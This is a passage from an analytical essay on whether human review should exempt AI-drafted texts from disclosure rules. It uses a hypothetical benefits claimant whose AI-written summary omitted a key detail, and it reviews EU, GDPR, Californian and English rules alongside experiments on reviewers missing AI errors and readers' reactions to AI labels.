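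The European Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, so the example may change. The Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as benefits from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. According to the Commission's draft on general principles, systems already in use when the rules start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. Even if a court ruled now that the office's summariser was high-risk, Oakes might wait more than three years for his notice.

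### Whether a summary can be a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, and all of them require safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include the right to have a human step in, to put one's own case and to contest the decision. The organisation must also give meaningful information about the logic involved.

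On a plain reading, Article 22 does not protect Oakes, because a human decided his claim. The SCHUFA ruling gives reason to ask whether it might still apply, since it treats a credit score that lenders draw strongly on as a decision in itself. The court reasoned partly that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank that made the formal decision could not explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would say that it had decided nothing.

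The same gap exists in the benefits office. The caseworker cannot explain why the wall is missing, because she didn't leave it out, and the software firm will say, correctly, that it never refused anyone a benefit. Her decision also draws very strongly on the summary, because it was the main thing she read. The sentence "Mr Oakes walks to his local shop, a distance of about 200 metres" nearly settles the test of whether he can walk 100 metres.

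There are good arguments against treating a summary as a decision under Article 22. A credit score is a prediction about a person, and bank staff know that a low one counts against the applicant. A summary doesn't inherently count for or against a claimant. The caseworker still had to apply the rules to it, and for another claimant the same software might have produced a summary that led to a successful claim. If any automated input that an official trusts counted as a decision, so would a machine translation or a transcript with one misheard number. Courts would be reluctant to accept that, so an ordinary summary will probably stay outside Article 22.

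The answer should depend on the facts of each office, though, and these could be collected. The most useful evidence would come from cases where the summary and the recording point to different results. If officials nearly always follow the recording in those cases, they are deciding for themselves. If they nearly always follow the summary, it is determining the outcome, as the credit score did, even when an official signs the decision. Counting how often decisions agree with summaries would not settle the question, because most summaries are presumably accurate.

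Oakes has a more modest right that applies whether or not the summary counts as a decision. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people get a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month, and statements about how far Oakes walks are personal data. He could ask for the summary and the recording, and then ask the office to correct any inaccuracies. He doesn't need to know that a model was involved, but he has to think of asking. This may be the strongest legal case for telling him about the model, since it could prompt him to ask.

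### Patient messages in California and court documents in England

Other lawmakers have made the same exemption for different documents. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and explain how the patient can reach a human. The disclaimer must come at the beginning of a letter or email. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

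Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. So if Oakes were a patient in California and a model drafted a message about the scan of his back, he would see a disclaimer only if no provider had reviewed it. The disclaimer therefore means that no clinician has read the message. This is more useful than putting "AI tools" on every letter, and a patient can act on it by calling the number provided. The exemption's weakness is that the law sets no minimum for review, so a doctor who skims forty drafts between appointments can omit the disclaimer just like one who opens the scan report each time.

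AB 3030 also covers only what the clinic sends to patients. If a model summarised the consultation for the medical record, and an insurer later relied on that summary to refuse a claim, the law would not have required the clinic to tell the patient that a model wrote it.

In England and Wales the Civil Justice Council, a public body that advises on the civil courts, consulted in 2026 on AI in court documents. It proposed that lawyers should not have to disclose AI use in documents such as written arguments, provided that the document names a lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. Accepting a named lawyer in place of disclosure seems right for this kind of document. A lawyer who cites an invented case can face sanctions from the court and from a regulator. More importantly, an opponent with a strong incentive to find mistakes will read the document within days and the judge can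 look up the cases, and none of these checks requires knowing who or what produced the first draft.

Hardly any of this holds for the benefits summary. The caseworker has no opponent, and Oakes, the person with a reason to look for mistakes, doesn't see the file the summary goes into. The caseworker is formally responsible for the decision, but she won't have to answer for a sentence that nobody has challenged.

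The Council did not extend its reasoning to witness statements at trial, for which it proposed a declaration that AI has not generated or altered the witness's evidence. The distinction makes sense, because a written argument belongs to the lawyer who signs it, while a witness statement is supposed to be the witness's account in their own words. The summary of Oakes's interview is much closer to a witness statement, because it is presented as what he said about his own body, even though an official signed it.

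### For and against the exemption

The simplest reason for the exemption is that, by convention, people do not have to disclose drafting help. Senior officials sign letters that a junior colleague drafted or that came from a template, and whoever signs is responsible for them. Exempting text that a person has reviewed extends this convention to models. It also keeps labels informative, because they do not appear on every text.

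The exemption also creates an incentive. As with California's chemical warnings, an organisation that dislikes the label can avoid it, in this case by having someone check the text, and checked texts are presumably better on average. Without the exemption, the rule would treat careful and careless editors alike and give the careless ones no reason to change.

The analogy breaks down because a laboratory can test whether a product contains less lead than it used to, but no comparable test shows that an editor examined the substance of an article. Usually only the organisation that benefits from claiming the review knows whether it happened. The exemption therefore rewards the claim, which takes much less work than the review. This wouldn't matter much if people reliably caught a model's mistakes whenever they looked, but experiments have to establish whether they do, and Oakes's caseworker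 looked and still missed one.

The exemption also removes the notice requirement where readers are least likely to suspect that AI was used. People may be wary of an unsigned text on an unfamiliar website, but they tend to trust a letter from a doctor or a file signed by an official. California's law on police reports, by contrast, requires disclosure even though an officer has to sign the report.

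Part of the difficulty is that lawmakers have used "review" for two different tasks. Any knowledgeable person can check a public article against the facts. To check an account of what Oakes said, a reviewer needs to have heard him or to go back to the recording, and even then may not realise that the wall matters. For accounts of this kind, the law could make the exemption depend on a review by the person described. The office could then leave the label off if it had sent Oakes the summary and given him time to correct it before the decision, even if it told him nothing about AI.

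## Experiments on people who write or review with a model's draft

Rules that drop the AI label after human review assume that the reviewer controls the final text. The benefits office assumes the same when it treats the caseworker's signature as proof that the summary is sound. Researchers have tested this assumption by watching people write with a model's help and by planting mistakes in drafts to see who finds them.

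### Writing with a biased assistant

The first line of research largely began with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested a sentence or two whenever they paused. They could accept its words one at a time or keep typing. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good when helping one group and bad when helping the other. Participants could not see these instructions.

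Independent judges then classified the posts sentence by sentence. People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote alone. Their opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of the people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

Haste explains some of this. Writers who finished in under 160 seconds leaned 0.38 towards the assistant's view on a scale from −1 to 1, but those who took four to six minutes, plenty of time to write five sentences, still leaned 0.20. Most participants did not notice that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. The share who did was 10% when it agreed with them and 30% when it disagreed.

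Oakes's caseworker is in a better position in some ways. She is reporting his account, so she can check the draft against a recording, and nobody instructed her software to make claimants look fit. The experiment shows that a one-sided assistant can influence a writer who doesn't notice it, but not how one-sided ordinary office products are.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people, both preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their methods beforehand. The details here come from Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. One group wrote alone, another had suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and a third read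 a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without help. On a five-point scale, people with the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people with suggestions accepted none of the suggested words, but their views shifted too.

The list is closer to Oakes's case, because his caseworker read a finished summary instead of writing it with the software. The half-point figure therefore probably overstates any effect on her. It applies more directly to an official who types a decision letter while the software finishes the sentences.

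The second experiment tested whether warning people helps. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks ahead. The participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned one way. Some were told before writing that the assistant was biased, and others were told immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". About three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

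The students in Cain and Moore's experiment on suggested answers also followed the suggestions despite warnings. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows how long the shift lasts. They also wonder whether a warning would work if it appeared alongside each biased suggestion. An office could do this only if it knew which sentences were biased, and then it would do better to fix them.

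Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues offer an explanation in *Reactive Writers* (2026) that fits office work quite well. They interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session with an opinionated assistant, and they analysed logs of 1,291 such sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out what they thought. Writers then spent their effort judging and building on the suggestions, and topics the assistant raised tended to appear in the essays even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could edit anything.

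The caseworker checks the summary in much the same way. She reads "Mr Oakes walks to his local shop" and asks herself whether he told her that, and he did. If she had first written down what she remembered about his walking, she might have included the wall. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. An office could adopt this habit with little effort by asking caseworkers to write one line under each heading before they open the summary, though none of these experiments tested that.

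### How a draft changes the impression a person makes

The caseworker's opinions matter less to Oakes than the impression he makes on paper. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured how a model's help alters that kind of impression. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three political proposals as a score, as bullet points and as a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from one of these. The researchers asked the writers to edit it until it reflected their opinion, then choose between it and their own. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might have been used.

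Writers edited the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better. But the model's paragraph gave readers a different impression of the writer. These figures leave out the paragraphs that writers liked less than their own.

| Readers' impression | Average change with AI help, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
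|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were better educated and better paid. The model's version raised confidence ratings most for writers who seemed unsure in their own words, adding 18.3 points near the bottom of the scale and 2.6 near the top. A remark like Oakes's, that it was hard to say how many good days he had, might disappear in a summary, although condensing an interview is a different job from rewriting an opinion. The model also distorted the ratings less when it had more of the writer's own words. Averaged over 20 of the ratings, the distortion was 10.5 points when the model saw only a score and 4.8 when it had a whole paragraph to rewrite. A summariser works from the full transcript, which should help, but it has to leave out most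 of the words.

In a second study, Röttger and colleagues tested disclaimers with 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a disclaimer before editing and again before choosing a version. One disclaimer read, "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme", an effect that most writers in the main study had said they didn't want. Writers who saw no disclaimer edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and preferred the model's version 57.8% of the time, and the disclaimers didn't reliably change either figure.

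The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers accept these drafts, but that may go too far. The notice described a general tendency, and a writer could believe it and still think this paragraph was an exception. The second study had no readers, so nobody could tell the writers what impression their text gave.

Selecting among the model's drafts worked better than warning the writer, but writers liked the results less. In a third study, telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help. The researchers then generated several drafts and used two further models, trained on the readers' ratings, to pick the one likely to distort least. This cut the added extremity by about 55%, but writers preferred the AI version only 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%. A firm that sells drafting software hears mostly from the staff who use it and hardly ever from the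 people the documents describe, so it has little commercial reason to reduce distortion if its users like the drafts less.

The distortions also affected readers' trust and opinions. In a trust game, 802 people decided how much of 20 pence to give a paragraph's author, knowing that the gift would triple and that the author could return some of it. They gave 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. Another 7,996 people gave their opinion on a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it, and AI-assisted paragraphs moved their opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. Both effects came mostly from paragraphs that the model had distorted heavily, for which readers gave 2.49 pence more and moved 2.87 points further. When the model had distorted a paragraph little, readers gave only 0.58 pence more, and the researchers found no significant extra persuasion.

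These are small effects from low-stakes tasks, and Röttger and colleagues accept that people may edit more carefully when their job depends on it. But the result is more worrying for claimants because the writers were editing descriptions of their own views, and most left the text alone. A caseworker has less reason to object when a draft misrepresents someone else.

Models don't always distort opinions in the same direction, which makes the distortion hard to allow for. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. Extensive use of a model was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took neither side, whereas the models in the British study made opinions look stronger. One likely reason for the difference is that those models always received the writer's position.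 The American comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the 55 people randomly given access to a model chose how much to use it, and those without a firm view may have used it more.

Their second test is more convincing. They took 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and asked three models to revise them. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models changed the meaning significantly. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars, because the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and reversed the reason, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits. The EU exempts grammar correction from its marking requirement, apparently on the assumption that such edits don't change the meaning.

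### Doctors who reviewed drafts with planted errors

These experiments deal with opinions, which have no correct answer, so they can't show how well people catch clear mistakes. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary-care doctors reviewed and edited AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictional patients. Four drafts contained serious errors: one misspelt a drug's name, one gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

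PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. Oakes's caseworker did the same when she corrected the year of his operation but kept the sentence about the shop. In a log that records only whether a reviewer made changes, all of these reviewers would appear careful.

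The study had no group of doctors writing replies from scratch, so it can't show how many would have missed the clot anyway. But it shows how much can get past a licensed doctor's review, which is all that California requires before a clinic can omit its disclaimer. Doctors may take more care with patients they know. But they probably see fewer errors in practice than the study's four in 18, and the researchers suspect that the good drafts made the doctors less vigilant. Better models would make that problem worse, because reviewers would see longer runs of good drafts between bad ones.

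A study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, does have the missing comparison. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but with a wrong suggestion even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. The radiologists also had the mammogram in front of them, whereas Oakes's caseworker would have had to open the recording.

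Clinicians answering real patients don't simply accept a model's drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies, and in live trials clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in the drafts can leave doctors with more editing. But researchers commonly measured how much text the clinicians changed, which doesn't show whether they corrected the errors, because a doctor can change a reply's tone and still leave a mistake in it.

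Review has worked well on at least one kind of document, notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks odd to someone who knows the subject, so a reviewer can catch it without returning to the source. That can't fully explain the result, because the doctors in Biro's study missed a misspelt drug name. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

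Careful editing also takes time. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes for each draft note. At that rate, the caseworker would need 54 minutes for Oakes's file and the eleven after it, not counting time to play the recordings.

### When a draft improves the decision

An experiment with benefits caseworkers gives the best evidence that a model can help. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 people from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who advise applicants for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. Thirty-one worked alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, varying the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

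On average, caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49% of the questions right. Those with the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73% accurate) got 57% right, and those with the most accurate (96% to 100%) got 76% right.

The averages don't show the effect of a wrong suggestion. For 35 questions, the researchers could compare people who saw a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none. The last column of this table is a further calculation from their figures. It gives the accuracy *p* at which the chatbot neither helps nor harms, found by solving *p* × (score with a correct suggestion) + (1 − *p*) × (score with a wrong one) = score alone.

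| Questions | Score alone | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Accuracy the chatbot needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

A chatbot that is right only a quarter of the time would still help with the hard questions, but it has to be right about 81% of the time to help with the easy ones. The 81% is rough because the easy row comes from only four questions. The calculation also assumes that caseworkers treat a suggestion the same way whether the chatbot is usually right or usually wrong. That seems to be true here, since their agreement with it did not vary significantly with its quality, and their estimates of its accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

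The person who has just interviewed Oakes can easily say what he told her about walking, so a summary is most likely to harm her judgement on the points she knows best. The second official wasn't on the call and would find the same question hard, so even an unreliable summary may leave him better informed than he would be without one. But he is also less able to tell when the summary is wrong.

The caseworkers in the experiment advise applicants and do not decide claims. Gosciak and colleagues asked them not to look anything up, so the experiment measured how people use a suggestion they cannot check. Staff who consult the source might do better, but perhaps not if they are busy. The researchers found that 37% of participants failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions, and thought this inattention was realistic. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, on a 14-week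 trial of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, reports that use tended to decline.

Researchers often measure over-reliance by how often people agree with a model when it is wrong, as *From Text to Trust* (2025) does. That measure includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. In the experiment, caseworkers were wrong on the 35 questions 81.5% of the time after a wrong suggestion and 62% of the time with no suggestion, so the chatbot accounts only for the difference, a little under 20 points. *From Text to Trust* also tested giving decision-makers extra analysis written by a model, and found no significant change in accuracy or in reliance on the AI.

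Experiments on summaries are smaller. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records, and the AI summary scored higher in 25 of 70 cases. Some of the human summaries lacked detail, and one left out something significant. But one AI summary said that the dose of a diabetes drug was raised because of "worsening control", when the record showed that the doctor raised it because the patient tolerated the lower dose. A reviewer who checked only whether the dose had gone up would have missed the error.

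Changes of tone are more common than invented facts like this. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and used another model to classify the tone. The summary's tone differed from the interview's in 22% to 26% of cases, most often because a negative interview became neutral. The models were small or old even then, and newer ones may do better. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, found that readers respond to a summary's slant. Among 2,004 people who looked at mock search results, those who saw a summary ended up with attitudes and policy preferences closer to its position than those who saw none. Neither study involved a decision about a person, so it is a reasonable guess that a softened tone would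 affect a claim like Oakes's.

Checking can use up the time that a draft saves. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight doctors answered questions about heart patients in an average of 9.45 minutes with an AI summary and the full record, and 10.30 minutes with the record alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a Kyoto trial with 17 doctors, in which editing a model's discharge summary took 59 seconds less than writing one. That difference was also not significant, and referral letters took longer with a model's draft. Law students gained much more in an experiment described in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), where their productivity rose by about 30% to over 100% on tasks such as drafting letters and complaints. The tasks differ, but an office that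 expects gains of that size from summaries may be relying on its staff to check lightly.

### What the person who signs can disclose

If the office asks the caseworker to state on each file what the model contributed, she has to remember it. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and to write a sentence about each idea. The participants did each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they had to identify where the ideas and sentences had come from.

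Participants remembered best when they had done everything themselves. By comparison, the odds of attributing the idea correctly were 95% lower when the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, and 86% lower when the person had supplied the idea and the chatbot had written the sentence. As a hypothetical example, if people were right 90% of the time about work that was entirely their own, their odds would be 9 to 1. Odds 95% lower would be 0.45 to 1, which means they would be right only about 31% of the time. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

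Using AI for both steps partly offset the memory loss, so memory was worst for mixed authorship, which is what human review usually produces. If a court or an appeal officer asks the caseworker months later which parts of the summary she wrote, she may sincerely give a wrong answer.

A saved first draft would show which words came from the model, but not what the caseworker would have written without it. In the autocomplete experiments, the opinions of people who accepted no suggestions still shifted, though their editing logs would have shown no text from the model. The caseworker's statement, "I reviewed this summary and corrected two points", would be true, but it would leave out the effect that mattered to Oakes, which is that she stopped thinking about how he gets to the shop.

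Her signature is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Readers take it to mean that the summary is right, but she knows only that she read it and saw nothing else wrong. Suppose caseworkers in the invented office from earlier sign every summary, including the 50 with a harmful error. If they miss two thirds of the errors, as Biro's doctors did, 33 remain. If they remove errors at the rate reported for speech-recognition notes, about six remain, but readers can't tell from the signatures which has happened.

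The office could estimate its own figure by adding fictional interviews with known errors to the caseworkers' queues, much as Biro and colleagues did with patient messages. Some of the errors would have to be omissions like the missing wall, because a test of only misheard words could overstate how many errors the reviewers catch.

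## Experiments on readers who are told that AI was used

If the caseworker's signature doesn't show that the summary is right, later readers have to be on guard. A label is supposed to get the second official to read the summary more carefully and Oakes to ask for the recording. Researchers have tested such labels on tens of thousands of people, usually by keeping the text the same and changing only what readers are told about its origin. These experiments have measured several different outcomes, and a label can affect one without affecting the others.

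### Trust in the author

Trust researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann describe a "transparency dilemma" in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025). In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors, they repeatedly found that people who said they had used AI were trusted less. Trust fell by 16% among students, 18% among investors and 20% among designers' clients, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The fall was only slightly smaller among readers who liked technology.

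Schilke and Reimann think that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work done with AI seems less legitimate. *Know Your Author* (2026) offers some support for the part about effort. Readers in that experiment rated a short story about the same whether it was labelled as written by a human or an AI, but they thought the writer had spent far less time on it when it had the AI label. The time hardly matters for a story if the result is good, but it matters a lot for a benefits file, because Oakes needed somebody to spend five minutes with the recording. A reader who took the AI label to mean that nobody had spent long on the work would have been right about his summary.

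The penalty for disclosing AI use depends on how much of the text came from AI and what the text is for. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, asked 261 people in Japan to read a text and rate its author. They then told each reader what share of the text AI had generated or edited, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences and asked for a second rating. The 18 texts ranged from a letter to a friend in hospital to a tutorial on new equipment, and GPT-4o had written all of them, whatever share readers were told. The higher the stated share, the more readers lowered their ratings of the author's trustworthiness, care, competence and likability. Ratings of trustworthiness, care and likability fell most for letters between people.

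Readers also commented on why they gave their ratings. The most common complaint, in 144 of 929 comments, was about the author's credibility or expertise, especially for descriptive texts such as news reports and tutorials. One reader, told that AI had produced 80% of such a text, objected that "it's unclear whether the author has actually verified that information". The same worry applies to Oakes's summary. Another 132 comments complained of a mechanical or awkward style, although the text had not changed since the first rating. In 183 comments, readers saw AI as a suitable assistant, mostly when its stated share was below half.

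Patients seem to mind less. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Each person imagined sending a message about a repeat prescription, a side effect or a scan that might show cancer, and saw a reply written by either doctors or GPT-3.5. The researchers randomly paired the replies with a statement crediting a clinician, a statement crediting AI, or no statement, so some people saw a doctor's reply labelled as AI.

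On a five-point scale, the model's replies scored 0.30 points higher than the doctors' for satisfaction and 0.43 higher for feeling cared for. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a statement naming the clinician, and by 0.09 compared with no statement. The researchers found no sign that the drop depended on who had written the reply or how serious the question was. A clinic that replaced its doctors' unlabelled replies with labelled AI drafts would therefore still gain about 0.21 points in satisfaction (0.30 − 0.09).

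Unlabelled replies scored about the same as those attributed to a clinician, probably because people assume a human author unless they learn otherwise. Of five possible disclosures, the most popular was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools", with 33% of first choices. It presents the doctor as the author and the model as a helper, which is misleading when the model writes the draft and the doctor only skims it before sending.

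However, patients' satisfaction is a poor measure of whether disclosure protects them. Doctors on the research team had checked the model's replies for accuracy, so wary patients had no known mistakes to catch. A patient could be just as pleased with a warm, detailed reply that overlooked a blood clot, as one of the drafts that Biro and colleagues gave to doctors did.

### The reward for keeping quiet

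In these experiments, readers penalised text for an AI label whether or not AI was involved. The Duke respondents marked down doctors' own replies when the label attributed them to AI. In the Japanese study, readers left 58 comments welcoming the statement that a text contained no AI, often praising its author's skill and sincerity, although a model had written every line. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tested unlabelled posts that AI had altered and found no loss of trust. Posts may even seem more credible when AI adds new material instead of only restyling them, although nobody has verified the additions.

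So people who admit to using AI pay for it, and people who say nothing usually don't, unless someone finds out. Schilke and Reimann found that discovery by others costs more trust than disclosure, and they suggest that being upfront may be the better policy. That depends on the odds. Someone who cares only about their reputation does better by hiding AI use when

chance of discovery × trust lost on discovery < trust lost by disclosing

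Suppose that disclosing AI use lowers trust by 16%, as it did among students, and that being found out lowers it by twice as much, an invented figure. Hiding AI use then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 50%. In the benefits office that chance is close to zero, because Oakes never sees the summary and has no reason to suspect that a model wrote it. Surveys and audits are needed to find out how often people act on this incentive to hide AI use.

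A mandatory rule could remove the choice of whether to disclose. Schilke and Reimann think the threat of exposure could make people comply if an organisation enforces the rule strictly, for instance with AI-text detectors, but this assumes that the detectors work. A line that a template prints on every letter needs no enforcement and doesn't reflect on any particular caseworker. But it has the same weakness as the 1,000 identical labels in the worked example, where no claimant could tell which letters contained an error.

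An organisation that writes its own notice can also soften the penalty through the wording. In a crowdfunding experiment, *How to Disclose?* (2026), people were more willing to back a project when its AI disclosure seemed authentic, partly because the creators then seemed more competent. This effect doesn't require the creators to have checked the AI's work carefully, so a careless organisation with a well-worded notice could benefit as much as a careful one.

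The trust penalty could also fall on the affected person, for example if Oakes uses a chatbot to write his request for a second look and says so. In an experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found an "AI penalty" both for text that a person writes with AI's help and for text that AI writes alone. Nakano's readers judged personal writing most harshly, and an account of one's own pain is very personal. None of these experiments used appeals, so this is a guess about how officials would react. If it is right, a rule that made both sides disclose would most disadvantage claimants who write badly or in a second language, since they have the most use for the help.

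### Whether readers still believe the text

Early experiments suggested that AI labels strongly affect how readers judge headlines. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that people thought a headline was less accurate, and were less willing to share it, when it was labelled as AI-generated. This held whether the headline was true or false, and whether a human or AI had written it. According to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*, the two researchers then told some readers what the label meant. The definitions ranged from AI improving only the clarity and style to AI choosing the topic and writing the whole article. Only readers given the strongest definition or none at all were sceptical, so people who see a label without a definition apparently assume that AI did everything.

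A headline gives readers little besides the label to judge by, and later studies with longer texts found smaller effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, so its result is easier to generalise than results from volunteers on survey websites. Everyone read an article about universal basic income on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also reduced interest in the policy but did not significantly change support for it.

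The label did less damage among people who had just read an explanation of generative AI, although the researchers had expected it to do more. This fits the headline experiments, since people who have some idea of what AI does in a newsroom may be less likely to imagine the worst. The reaction the British study recorded in mid-2024, when 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, may therefore have weakened since.

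The clearest test of persuasion is *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues. They asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, from 0 to 100. The participants then read a message from GPT-4o in favour of the policy and rated it again. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

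Support rose by 9.74 points on average. Among people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the labelled group's support rose 0.11 points more than that of people who saw no label, effectively no difference. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −1.73 to 1.96, so a label might reduce the 9.7-point rise by 1.7 points, but probably not by much more. Ratings of the message's accuracy didn't change significantly either. Only older participants reacted noticeably, moving about 3 points less after an AI label than after a human one.

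By contrast, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, mention work by Teigen and colleagues in which labelling political arguments as AI-generated could reduce their effect. The wording of the labels may explain some of the difference, because "expert AI model", the phrase Gallegos and colleagues used, sounds more reliable than plain "AI". Gallegos and colleagues also chose topics on which few people have firm views and messages that relied on evidence. They suggest that logical, fact-based arguments are credible whoever makes them.

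That explanation makes the result harder to apply to Oakes. An argument for paying student athletes gives reasons that a reader can weigh without knowing who wrote it. The sentence "Mr Oakes walks to his local shop" gives no reasons, so the second official has to take it on trust. Its origin ought to matter more to him, and a label might have more effect than it had on the policy messages. But the students in Cain and Moore's experiment had no reason to follow a random number, and they still followed it after a warning.

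*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) concerns chatbots that tend to agree with their users. A basic notice that the adviser was an AI did not change users' opinions of it. Notices that described its tendency to agree lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but barely changed how far users followed its advice.

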